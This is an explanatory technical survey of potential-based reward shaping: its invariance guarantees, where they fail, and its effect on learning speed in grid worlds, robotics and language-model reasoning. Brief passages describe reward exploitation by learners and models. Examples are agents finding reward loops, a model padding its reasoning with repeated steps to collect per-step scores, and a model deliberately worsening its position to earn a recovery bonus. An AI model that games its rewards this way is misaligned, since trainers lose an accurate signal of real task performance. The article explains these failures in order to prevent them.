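This treats the task as five stages of equal length. The formula includes 0.5 because the agent is, on average, halfway through its current stage. With t = 50, Φ starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag, to −25 after two flags and −5 after all four. It rises by the final 5 when the agent reaches the goal, where the potential is zero.

These rewards resemble the subgoal bonuses that designers had chosen by hand, but the agent can collect each one only once. After the agent picks up a flag, the flag remains picked up, so returning to it earns nothing. If the agent could drop a flag, it would lose the 10 it had earned by picking it up.

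The flag potential is the same everywhere within a stage, so the agent has to search for the next flag without guidance, but each search is much shorter than a search for the entire route. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate of the number of steps remaining. They report that distance and subgoal potentials can reduce learning time substantially. The tests are small, and the designers knew the layout well enough to estimate how far the agent still had to go, which is much harder in a task such as chess.

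An approximate potential can be useful even when the designer cannot estimate the remaining cost. Parr gives the example of a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the only task reward is a penalty for a crash. At first, all states other than a crash look the same to the agent. If Φ is minus the angle between the pole and the vertical, the agent gets evidence that letting the pole tip is bad long before it learns how tipping leads to a crash.

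### The ideal potential

Both grid potentials estimate V∗, the optimal value of each state under the task reward. If the designer could set Φ equal to V∗, the optimal value of every state under R + F would be

V'(s) = V∗(s) − V∗(s) = 0

The value of each action would become Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. This is also the average immediate reward for that action. An agent that maximized only its next reward would therefore act optimally, with no credit assignment problem to solve. Parr points out that value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state when P and R are known, would converge in a single round if it started from zero.

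In the ten-state chain with γ = 0.9, advancing would always give a total reward of zero, even at the last step, where the task reward of 1 cancels the fall in potential from 1 to 0. A wrong action would give about −0.04 in state 1 and −0.61 in state 9. An agent that starts with a table of zeros and always picks the action with the highest estimate would make at most one mistake in each state, because the estimate for the wrong action falls below zero as soon as the agent tries it. It would reach the goal in at most 54 steps, compared with an average of 1,022 without shaping.

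A designer who knew both V∗ and the transition probabilities could work out the best action directly, and in the chain there would be nothing left to learn. V∗ is still useful as a target, and Klassen suggests approximating it, as the distance and flag potentials do. Parr notes that a poor approximation can slow convergence and make the agent waste effort exploring the wrong states, even though the optimal policy remains the same.

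## Where the invariance guarantee holds and where it fails

The proof that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged assumes that the potential depends only on the state and never changes, that the leftover term γᵏΦ(sₖ) shrinks to zero, and that only one agent is learning. Researchers have since relaxed each assumption. Some form of the guarantee usually still holds, but it then depends on details that are easy to get wrong.

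### Potentials over states and actions

Designers often know more about actions than about states. A driving instructor can tell a learner to brake when the car ahead brakes, without being able to score every traffic situation. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. In their look-ahead advice, the added reward is

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

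where a' is the action the agent takes next. The added rewards still telescope, but their total is now −Φ(s, a), so

Q'(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

This shift differs between actions, so it can change which one has the highest value. Suppose two actions have values of 5 and 3 under R, and the designer correctly gives the better one a potential of 4 and the other a potential of 0. Their values under R + F are 1 and 3. An agent that picks the higher value now picks the worse action, because the better action's higher potential lowered its value more.

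To prevent this, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses:

π(s) = argmax [Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a)]

This restores the values of 5 and 3. It also lets the advice help early in training, because the agent picks the action with the highest potential while the table still contains only zeros.

Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one instead:

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − γ⁻¹Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

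From time t onwards, these rewards add up to −γ⁻¹Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The agent has already taken aₜ₋₁, so its current choice cannot affect the total, and it can compare returns without a correction. However, the total depends on how the agent reached the state, which an ordinary table of states and actions does not record. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), note that Wiewiora and his co-authors provided the theoretical framework only for look-ahead advice.

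### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by basing it on the agent's latest value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out that earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential. They extended the guarantee to added rewards of the form

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

where t is the time at which the agent arrives in s, and t + 1 the time at which it arrives in s'. When the agent enters a state, it receives the discounted potential that the state has at that moment. When it leaves, it must pay back the same potential, even if the designer has changed Φ in the meantime. The terms then cancel as before, and the total is −Φ₀(s₀).

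Suppose there is no discounting, and a state's potential is 5 when the agent enters but drops to 2 before the agent leaves. If the program subtracts the current potential on exit, the agent gains 5 on entry, loses 2 on exit, and keeps 3. It can then gain reward by visiting states whose potential is about to fall, which potential-based shaping was meant to prevent.

The potentials must also stay bounded throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma's 2026 survey, cautions that the scope of the guarantee depends on what determines the potential Φ. If Φ follows a schedule set in advance, it is enough to include time in the state, but if Φ depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to a much larger problem whose state includes those estimates. Bahrpeyma argues that invariance in the original task does not follow,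 although this is his reading of the theorem and not part of it.

Even with correct pairing, old estimates can rank actions wrongly for a while. Suppose two actions are worth 3 and 5 under R. The agent last tried the first when the state's potential was 0, and the second when it was 4. Its estimates are then 3 − 0 = 3 and 5 − 4 = 1, so the worse action looks better. The first estimate stays at 3 until the agent tries that action again, when it drops to −1 if the potential is still 4.

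### Episodes that end

Most agents train in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state. If this happens after T steps, the total added reward is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term no longer vanishes, and it depends on where and when the episode ends. According to Bahrpeyma, *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) showed that this can change the solution the learner converges to.

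Suppose an agent can leave a room through two exits, with γ = 1. Exit A gives a task reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while exit B gives no task reward and has a potential of 5. If the starting state has a potential of 0, the shaped return is 1 for leaving through A and 5 for leaving through B. The agent therefore prefers B, although only A gives a task reward. A designer could easily create this situation by basing the potential on closeness to the goal, if a failure state lies near the goal.

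The usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Leaving through A then still gives 1, and leaving through B gives 0. Any potential the agent gained on the way to B is lost at the exit.

With discounting, the original proof avoids this problem because it assumes the task never ends. An agent that stayed in B forever would receive γ × 5 − 5 on each further step. The discounted sum of these penalties is −5, which cancels the potential the agent received for entering. But an ordinary training program stops at the exit, so the agent never receives the penalties.

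With discounting, a nonzero potential at even a single terminal state can break the guarantee. If the goal gives a reward of 1 but has a potential of −5, arriving after T steps contributes γᵀ⁻¹ − 5γᵀ to the return. With γ = 0.9 this is negative for every T, so the agent does better by never arriving. Time limits raise the same issue. If an episode stops after 10,000 steps, the potential must be zero at that point, whatever state the agent is in.

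Setting terminal potentials to zero preserves the optimal policy but can produce odd rewards within an episode. In the pole-and-cart example, where Φ was minus the pole's angle, the agent loses potential as the pole tips over and, if the crash has a potential of zero, gets all of it back on the last step. The added rewards still sum to −Φ(s₀) over the whole episode, but an agent that has not yet learned to look ahead may treat the crash as a reward.

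### Turning any advice into a potential

Some kinds of advice are easier to express directly as a reward than as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent then repeats it, the added reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement to take the action.

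Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for translating any advice reward, R†, into a potential. While the agent learns Q, it also learns Φ as a second value function, using the negative of the advice as its reward:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)]

Here β is the step size for Φ. When this process settles, the term in brackets averages zero, so on average

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

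The left-hand side is the look-ahead reward, so the agent receives the advice the expert specified, in a form that appears to be potential-based.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid where the agent starts in the top left corner and receives a reward only in the bottom right. The advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When they added this directly to the task reward, the agent found a loop that earned positive reward, and its performance got worse over time. When they translated the same advice into a potential, the agent learned much faster than one without advice. The method also outperformed several alternatives at balancing a pole on a cart.

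Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. Look-ahead advice requires the agent to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that this potential was the initial one, Φ₀. They set Φ₀ to zero and concluded that no correction was needed. But the calculation holds only for the first state and action the agent visits. At time t, the shift is −Φₜ(s, a), and Φₜ is no longer zero.

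The mistake also follows from what the method achieves. If the added reward equals R† on average, an agent that chooses actions without a correction maximises R + R†, as if the expert had added the advice directly. In the grid world, Φ may have been too far from its final values during the 100 episodes for the agent to find the loop.

The original experiments had used only helpful advice, so Behboudian and colleagues tried harmful advice in a 2 × 2 grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the expert also gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. The agent failed to reach the optimal policy, even when they raised its initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.5. When they made the agent add Φₜ back, it reached the optimal policy. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

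Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a delay, since the latest Φ differs from the values that shaped the earlier rewards. Some algebra makes the effect clear. Let Z = Q' + Φ be the sum that the corrected agent uses to compare actions. Substituting the added reward into the learning rule gives

change in Z(s, a) = α[r + γZ(s', a') − Z(s, a)] + change in Φ(s, a)

The first term is the update an agent without advice would make. The advice enters only through the second term, where it has the wrong sign. Φ learns from −R†, so advice that rewards an action lowers that action's Φ and makes it look worse.

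Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only, learns Φ from the advice as before, and chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner, so bad advice cannot change the policy it converges to. This resembles Whitehead's critic from 1991, whose advice also faded and never entered the Q-values.

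PIES found the optimal policy in the 2 × 2 grid with both good and bad advice. It also learned faster than the agent without advice in the larger grid and on the cart. However, the designer has to choose C, which sets how quickly the advice fades out. In the 2 × 2 grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50, and the best was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. The designer therefore needs to know how good the advice is to choose C well.

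### Several agents

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual model is a stochastic game, in which the players' joint actions determine the next state and each player has its own reward. Researchers look for a Nash equilibrium instead of an optimal policy, which no longer makes sense as a goal for the whole group. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

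Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of these games. Each player i can have its own potential, with

Fᵢ(s, s') = γΦᵢ(s') − Φᵢ(s)

and a potential of zero in terminal states. If the other players keep their policies fixed, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Shaping lowers the value of each of its policies by the same amount, Φᵢ(s), so a change of policy is worthwhile after shaping only if it was worthwhile before. They also proved the converse. For any other kind of added reward, there may be a game in which shaping changes the equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko had published a proof that potential-based shaping is sufficient in 2011, while this work was under review.

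The result does not determine which equilibrium the agents learn, and a game can have several of very different quality. Suppose two robots have to meet at one of two sites. Each robot gets a reward of 10 if they meet at the first, 5 if they meet at the second, and nothing if they go to different sites. Both meetings are equilibria, since a robot that switches sites alone gets nothing. A potential that rises towards one site may lead the robots to learn to meet there, whether or not it is the better site. Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can significantly improve the final joint policy of several agents, which is possible because shaping can change the equilibrium they learn. For the same reason, a poor potential can do lasting harm even when the guarantee holds.

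### Replay buffers, critics and normalised rewards

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists the assumptions behind each guarantee. Its summary describes the theorems for fixed and changing potentials as statements about the decision problem, which do not show that a neural network trained to solve it will learn the right policy.

Many programs use a replay buffer, which stores past steps so that the agent can learn from them repeatedly. The stored rewards remain correct if the potential is fixed, but if it changes, the program can combine steps whose rewards were computed with different potentials. Suppose the buffer holds a step into state B from when B had a potential of 5, and a step out of B from a later visit, when the potential was 2. Both rewards were correct when they were stored, but without discounting, a learner that combines them overvalues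 the route through B by 3.

The program could instead recalculate the added reward with the current potential each time it reuses a step. If it updates both Φ(s) and Φ(s'), every batch has a valid potential-based reward with the same optimal policies, but the values the agent must learn shift whenever Φ changes. If it updates only Φ(s') and keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel, so the guarantee fails. Bahrpeyma suggests keeping the potential fixed for a period, then emptying or reweighting the buffer before changing it. This wastes some of the stored experience, and he found no controlled study that compares the options.

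Bahrpeyma gives a recent example of an invariance claim that is hard to check. Müller and Kudenko (2026) train a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model, which judges images of the agent's behaviour. They periodically retrain the potential and recalculate the rewards in the buffer, and they cite the 2012 theorem as their guarantee. Bahrpeyma says that their description leaves unclear whether they recalculate both terms, and that the theorem does not directly cover either case.

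A critic is a learned estimate of value, usually a neural network, that guides the agent's choices. Its training targets often include its own estimates (bootstrapping), as in Q-learning. A changing potential keeps moving these targets. If the potential also comes from the critic, the critic's errors feed into the reward that trains it. Researchers have analysed this feedback for tables of values, but the survey finds that the usual theorems do not cover it for neural networks.

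Normalisation, which rescales rewards to a convenient range, can also upset the cancellation. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number changes no optimal policy, but many programs adjust the divisor during training. If the divisor is 1 when the agent enters a state with a potential of 5 and 2 when it leaves, the agent gains 5 and then loses only 2.5, for a net gain of 2.5. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 is worse. A loop that gives 1 on each of five steps and −5 on the sixth adds up to zero without clipping, but to 4 per lap with it. The survey recommends monitoring the task reward and the added reward separately, so that the designer can see when normalisation changes the balance between them.

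### The best policy and the policy a learner reaches

Even when every condition holds, policy invariance guarantees only that the optimal policies stay the same, not that a learner will find one in the time available.

In the ten-state chain with γ = 0.9, suppose a designer mistakenly gives state 1 a potential of 1 and every other state 0. Advancing is still the best action in state 1, with a value under R + F of about −0.57 compared with −0.61 for the wrong action. Now suppose a Q-learner starts with a table of zeros, uses a step size of 1, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The first time it advances from state 1, it receives −1 and its estimates for state 2 are still zero, so its estimate for advancing becomes −1.

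The wrong action in state 1 carries a penalty of only 0.1 each time. As the agent repeats it, the action's estimated value falls from −0.1 to −0.19 and then −0.27, approaching −1 but never reaching it. So once the agent is back in state 1, it never advances again. Without shaping, the same learner learns the whole chain. Occasional random actions would eventually free the shaped agent, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

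In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every potential does not change which policies are optimal. However, Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that such shifts measurably affect how well shaping works with neural networks.

An added reward that changes the optimal policy may still do little harm if training is short. When Harutyunyan and colleagues added their advice directly to the task reward, the agent's performance got worse over time as it discovered the loop, so stopping earlier would have given it a better policy.

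## Whether shaping speeds up learning, and why

Potential-based shaping greatly reduced training time in Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, but a badly chosen potential left a learner stuck in the ten-state chain. The results differ because of how the potential affects the learner's estimates early in training.

### Shaping as a different starting table

Wiewiora compared two Q-learners. The first receives potential-based shaping rewards. The second receives only the task reward, but its initial estimate for every action in a state s is higher than the first's by Φ(s). He proved that if both learn from the same experience, each update changes both learners' estimates by the same amount.

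The proof needs only one update. Suppose the second learner's estimates are still exactly Φ higher than the first's, so that Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Φ(s). Both learners take action a in state s, receive a task reward r and arrive in s'. Q-learning moves each estimate by the step size α times an error. For the first learner, the error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q₁(s', a') − Q₁(s, a)

and for the second it is

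r + γ max [Q₁(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q₁(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both estimates therefore change by the same amount. Since they differ by Φ(s) at the start, they still differ by Φ(s) after every update.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, Φ(s) = 2 and Φ(s') = 3, with no task reward on this step. The first learner's estimates start at zero, and it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so its estimate for s rises from 0 to 0.35. The second learner's estimates start at 2 for s and 3 for s'. Its error is also 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so its estimate for s rises from 2 to 2.35.

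The two learners also behave identically if they use what Wiewiora calls an advantage-based rule, in which the probability of choosing an action depends only on the differences between the estimates in that state. Examples are greedy choice, ε-greedy choice and the Boltzmann rule, which favours higher estimates smoothly. A rule that picks actions in proportion to their estimates doesn't qualify, because with estimates of 1 and 3 it would pick the better action 75% of the time, but with 4 added to both, only 58% of the time. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other methods that learn from successive estimates, but the result requires a fixed potential.

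The equivalence explains why the learner in the chain got stuck. The equivalent unshaped learner starts with estimates of 1 for both actions in state 1 and 0 everywhere else. The first time it advances, its estimate for advancing drops to 0. The wrong action leads back to state 1, so repeating it lowers its estimate only to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, and never to 0. The potential had the same effect as setting the initial estimates for state 1 too high, and staying there corrected them too slowly.

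If shaping only changes the initial table, Wiewiora sees little reason to use it for tasks with a manageable number of separate states, and recommends putting the potential Φ into the table instead. He thinks shaping might help when states are continuous and the agent has to use a restricted representation, such as a neural network, instead of a table, but he leaves the analysis to others. To start a network at Φ, the designer would have to find weights that reproduce Φ across all the states, and the network may be unable to represent it. A shaping reward only requires the program to calculate Φ for the two states it has just seen.

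### When a perfect potential does not help

The equivalence also means that how well a potential works depends on the values the table starts with. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even the ideal potential V∗ can fail if those values are unsuitable. In a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal, an agent using V∗ quickly learned a good route when every estimate started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when the estimates started at 1 or −1.

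To see why, suppose every estimate starts at the same value q. The first update in a state moves an estimate towards r' + γq, where r' is the total of task reward and shaping. The estimate therefore rises only if

r' > (1 − γ)q

With V∗ as the potential, r' is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. If q = 1 and γ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.05, so even the best action's estimate falls when the agent first tries it, and the agent then tries the others. If q = −1, the right-hand side is −0.05. Far from the goal, where V∗ is small, r' for a step in the wrong direction is between −0.05 and 0, so the estimate for that step rises, and a greedy agent keeps repeating whichever action it tried first. The best starting value is slightly below 0, because then only the best action's estimate rises.

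Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to the reward for every step between such states. Choosing

b = (1 − γ)q − (task reward per step)

cancels the mismatch. They tested this on a grid with three initial values, using a potential based on the distance to the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal, only the runs with the matching shift found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

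With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift produced runs that either converged very quickly or did not converge at all. If q = 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the potential of every non-terminal state falls by 20. Since terminal potentials must be zero, the agent gains about 20 in shaping reward whenever an attempt ends, including when it runs out of time. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an attempt.

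They also tested the shift with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must build momentum to climb a hill and receives −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, only a rough guide because the car must slow down each time it turns back. Of the versions they tried, including one without shaping, only those with shifts of 0 and 1 reliably solved the task. A shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives +1 per step, shifts of 0 or below gave faster learning than no shaping, while positive shifts left performance close to zero.

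Shifting the potential does not stop shaping from penalizing some small improvements. If the potential rises by δ in one step, the shaping reward is γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s), which is negative unless δ is more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, progress of less than about 0.5 in a step earns a penalty. When potentials are negative, small setbacks can earn a reward for the same reason. These penalties and rewards can mislead a learner early in training.

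### The reward horizon

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains learning speed by the delay before useful feedback arrives, which it calls the reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that an optimal policy might visit, an agent can find the right next action by considering only the rewards of the next H steps. The difference in return between the best plan over those steps and the other plans must also be large enough, relative to the randomness in their returns, for the agent to recognise the best plan from a reasonable number of trials.

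In the ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, the horizon is nine, because an agent in state 1 sees no difference between the actions until it has advanced nine times. With two actions per state, it has 2⁹ = 512 sequences of nine actions to compare. A small bonus for every advance reduces the horizon to one, so the agent only has to compare two actions in each state.

Frequent rewards do not always reduce how far ahead an agent has to look. If they are larger for moves in the wrong direction, the agent has to look far enough ahead for the task reward to outweigh them.

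Laud and DeJong built an algorithm around this idea. When the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, it tries every plan of length H from there, fixes the best first action and moves on. They proved that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with H but only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states that matter for a good policy, regardless of how many other states the task has. Shaping can therefore save a great deal of time in a large task if the designer knows enough to shorten the horizon.

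A test of the idea on an ordinary learner used Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration on a simulated two-legged walker. It compared different delays for a shaping reward that already worked well. One version gave the reward after every action, and the others gave the average reward over the last 5 or 15 actions at the end of each interval. An attempt lasted about 30 actions, and the results are averages over ten experiments.

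| Shaping reward | Attempts before the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The delayed versions contained the same knowledge about walking, so the comparison is a good but imperfect test of timing. Laud and DeJong gave the average reward over each interval instead of the sum, so the delayed rewards were also smaller in total. A delay of 15 actions roughly tripled the training time, so the slowdown was far from exponential. The exponential growth applies to an algorithm that tries every plan, and Q-learning can do better by passing value back from one state to the next.

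Laud later described the reward that shortens the horizon as far as possible, to one, while preserving the optimal policy. He called it opportunity value, the benefit of being in the state an action leads to instead of the state the agent started from. Its effect is much like that of shaping with V∗ as the potential. Like V∗, it is not known in advance, so Laud approximated it with subgoals and learned estimates.

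### Ruling out parts of the task

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) study how much a rough guess at V∗ helps. They start with UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so it explores everything that might still be good. Such algorithms avoid the exponentially long waits of random exploration, but in the worst case they still have to visit every state.

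The designer supplies a guess Ṽ of each state's value and a factor β, such that the true value V∗ is never more than βṼ. The algorithm makes the exploration bonus smaller where Ṽ is small and caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ.

The cap can spare the agent from exploring whole regions. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 0.8, and a wrong turn leads to a corridor whose first state has a guessed value of 0.3. With β = 2, the corridor can be worth at most 0.6, so the agent stops entering it after a few visits and never explores the rest. With β = 3, the cap is 0.9, so the agent has to search the corridor to find out that it is worse.

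Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term in their bound on regret is

Hβ × (largest Ṽ) × √(SAT)

Here H is the length of an attempt, A the number of actions, T the number of attempts, and S the number of states that the guess cannot rule out. The comparable bound without shaping has H² in front, and its S includes every state. If an agent starts in the middle of a maze and the guess rules out half of it, the square root falls by about 29%. Shaping also replaces one factor of H with β times the largest Ṽ, which can lower the bound much more in a long task with a small total reward.

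In small mazes, with guesses made by multiplying V∗ by random factors, the algorithm with both changes generally had the lowest regret. It helped more in a double corridor, where one side was irrelevant, than in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Moderate errors in the guess made little difference, but large ones hurt performance, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

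Gupta and colleagues use the guess in the algorithm's bonuses and caps instead of adding it to the reward, so their theorem does not cover Q-learning or the reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Their explanation of why such knowledge is useful still applies. A good guess spares the agent from exploring places that cannot be better. Gupta and colleagues also observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and usually prefer hand-designed rewards that may change the optimal policy.

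### A humanoid that learns to run

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared the two practices directly in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. The baseline reward function rewarded the robot for following the commands and penalised jerky movement, high torques and falls. They then added three common shaping terms to encourage an upright body, a body height near 0.6 metres and a regular leg posture.

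In one condition, the robot received these terms directly on every step. In another, it received only the change in each term from one step to the next, so the terms acted as potentials. A third condition used the baseline reward alone. Jeon and colleagues tuned the weights by hand, trained each version ten times, and evaluated all of them by the baseline reward.

All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but the paper describes the gain as marginal. Its runs differed less from each other, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline.

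Potential-based shaping had a clearer advantage when the weight of one shaping term at a time was varied from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Performance changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. With direct rewards, a large weight led the robot to satisfy the shaping term at the expense of running. A large reward for an upright body was especially harmful, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the directly shaped robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designer's target, while the potential-based one ran at 0.639 metres.

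Their shaping reward was not strictly potential-based. The learner discounted future rewards with γ = 0.99, but training was unstable when the shaping term used the same factor, so Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in that term. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. Some algebra shows how much it gives up:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s')

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping, and the rest is a direct reward at one hundredth of full strength. The direct reward is probably too weak to distort the robot's gait much, even at ten times the tuned weight.

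The reward horizon probably explains why the gain in speed was small. The baseline already gave the robot feedback on every step about whether it was following the commands, so the shaping terms had little delay left to remove. In a task with a reward only at the end, the same potentials might have sped up learning much more.

### Potentials without a designer

A designer with no good potential can try using the agent's own value estimates. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential of each state to η times the agent's current estimate of that state's value, where the designer chooses the number η. They tested the method on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting, and report that training was faster overall and that aggregate results were best when η was about 2.

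For each game, they also compared the unshaped agent with the shaped agent at the best of six values of η. Choosing the best value after seeing the scores favours shaping even if shaping has no effect, so the aggregate curves are better evidence. Their convergence proof for the tabular case requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.005 for γ = 0.99, but the values they tested on Atari ranged from 0.5 to 10.

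It is also less obvious why this potential should help, since it contains nothing the agent does not already know. Write V for the agent's current estimate of a state's value. For the action that the agent rates highest, the error in the Q-learning update becomes

r + (1 + η)[γV(s') − V(s)]

This is the same as dividing the reward by 1 + η and making the learning step 1 + η times as large. With η = 2, the step is three times as large. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger step, which a designer could also set directly.

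Potentials can also come from a formal description of the task, and their effect still depends on the learner. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within safety rules while they learn, tested an automatically generated potential in a grid world. One learner became slightly unstable and settled on a worse policy, while another collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. A different shaping scheme, based on cycles in the task description, helped both.

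### Progress rewards for language models

The credit assignment problem also arises when language models solve problems in several steps. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and receive a single reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. To give earlier feedback, researchers treat the text written so far as the state and use the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer from there as its potential.

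Suppose the potential is a model's estimated chance of success, which is 0.2 before its first step and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after its first three steps. Without discounting, each step earns the change in that estimate, so the three steps earn +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5. A correct final answer earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the potential returns to zero at the end. The total is 0.8, or 1 − 0.2. A wrong answer would earn −0.9, for a total of −0.2. The totals for correct and wrong answers still differ by 1, whatever steps led to them.

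If the reward for each step were the score itself, the model would receive 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.8 before the answer. It could then write ten more steps that repeat what it has already written, keep its chance at 0.9, and receive another 9. If the reward were the difference between successive scores, these ten steps would add nothing to the total.

Whether step rewards add any information depends on how the trainer assigns credit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that if the trainer adds up the step rewards for a whole response, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only a bonus for the finished response's score. If the final potential is zero, that bonus disappears too.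 From the total, the trainer cannot tell that the second step in the example undid some progress.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, therefore credit each segment of the reasoning separately. They divide a response at points where the model is most uncertain about its next word. At each point, they have the model answer immediately several times, and use the share of correct answers as the potential. Each segment is credited with the final outcome plus 0.3 times

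γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)

The factor γₖ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the chance of success unchanged at 0.9 can receive a reward of 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, while the penalty is only 0.01 if the chance stays at 0.1. Ai and colleagues deliberately give up policy invariance to encourage shorter reasoning. They also prove that correct solutions still score higher than incorrect ones, so a solution that is short but wrong cannot outscore a correct one.

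They compared this method with GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, and with Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), a 2025 method that gives each segment a bonus equal to the final outcome minus the potential at its start. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) per response in brackets.

| Base model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
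|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

On small models, SHAPE was 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than GRPO and used 23 to 32% fewer tokens. The shaping term may not account for the whole gain, because the method also gives more credit to uncertain words within each segment. Each estimate of the potential requires the model to generate extra answers, so the shorter responses don't necessarily reduce the compute needed for training.

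Ai and colleagues warn that MRT's bonus could lead a model to worsen its position in order to get a larger bonus for recovering. A segment that starts from a potential of 0.1 and ends in success gets a bonus of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for one that starts from 0.9. The danger is real if a trainer adds up the bonuses as rewards. It is smaller if the bonus only determines how strongly to reinforce the segment that follows, because the potential at the start is already fixed and cannot favour one continuation over another.

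*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) models the chance that the reasoning so far contains no fatal mistake, and uses the logarithm of that chance as the potential. This chance can only fall as steps are added. Each step's reward is the logarithm of its chance of being correct, given that the earlier steps were. If two steps have chances of 0.9 and 0.8, their rewards add up to log 0.9 + log 0.8 = log 0.72, the logarithm of the chance that both are correct. Since no step's reward can be above zero, the model cannot raise its total by adding steps.

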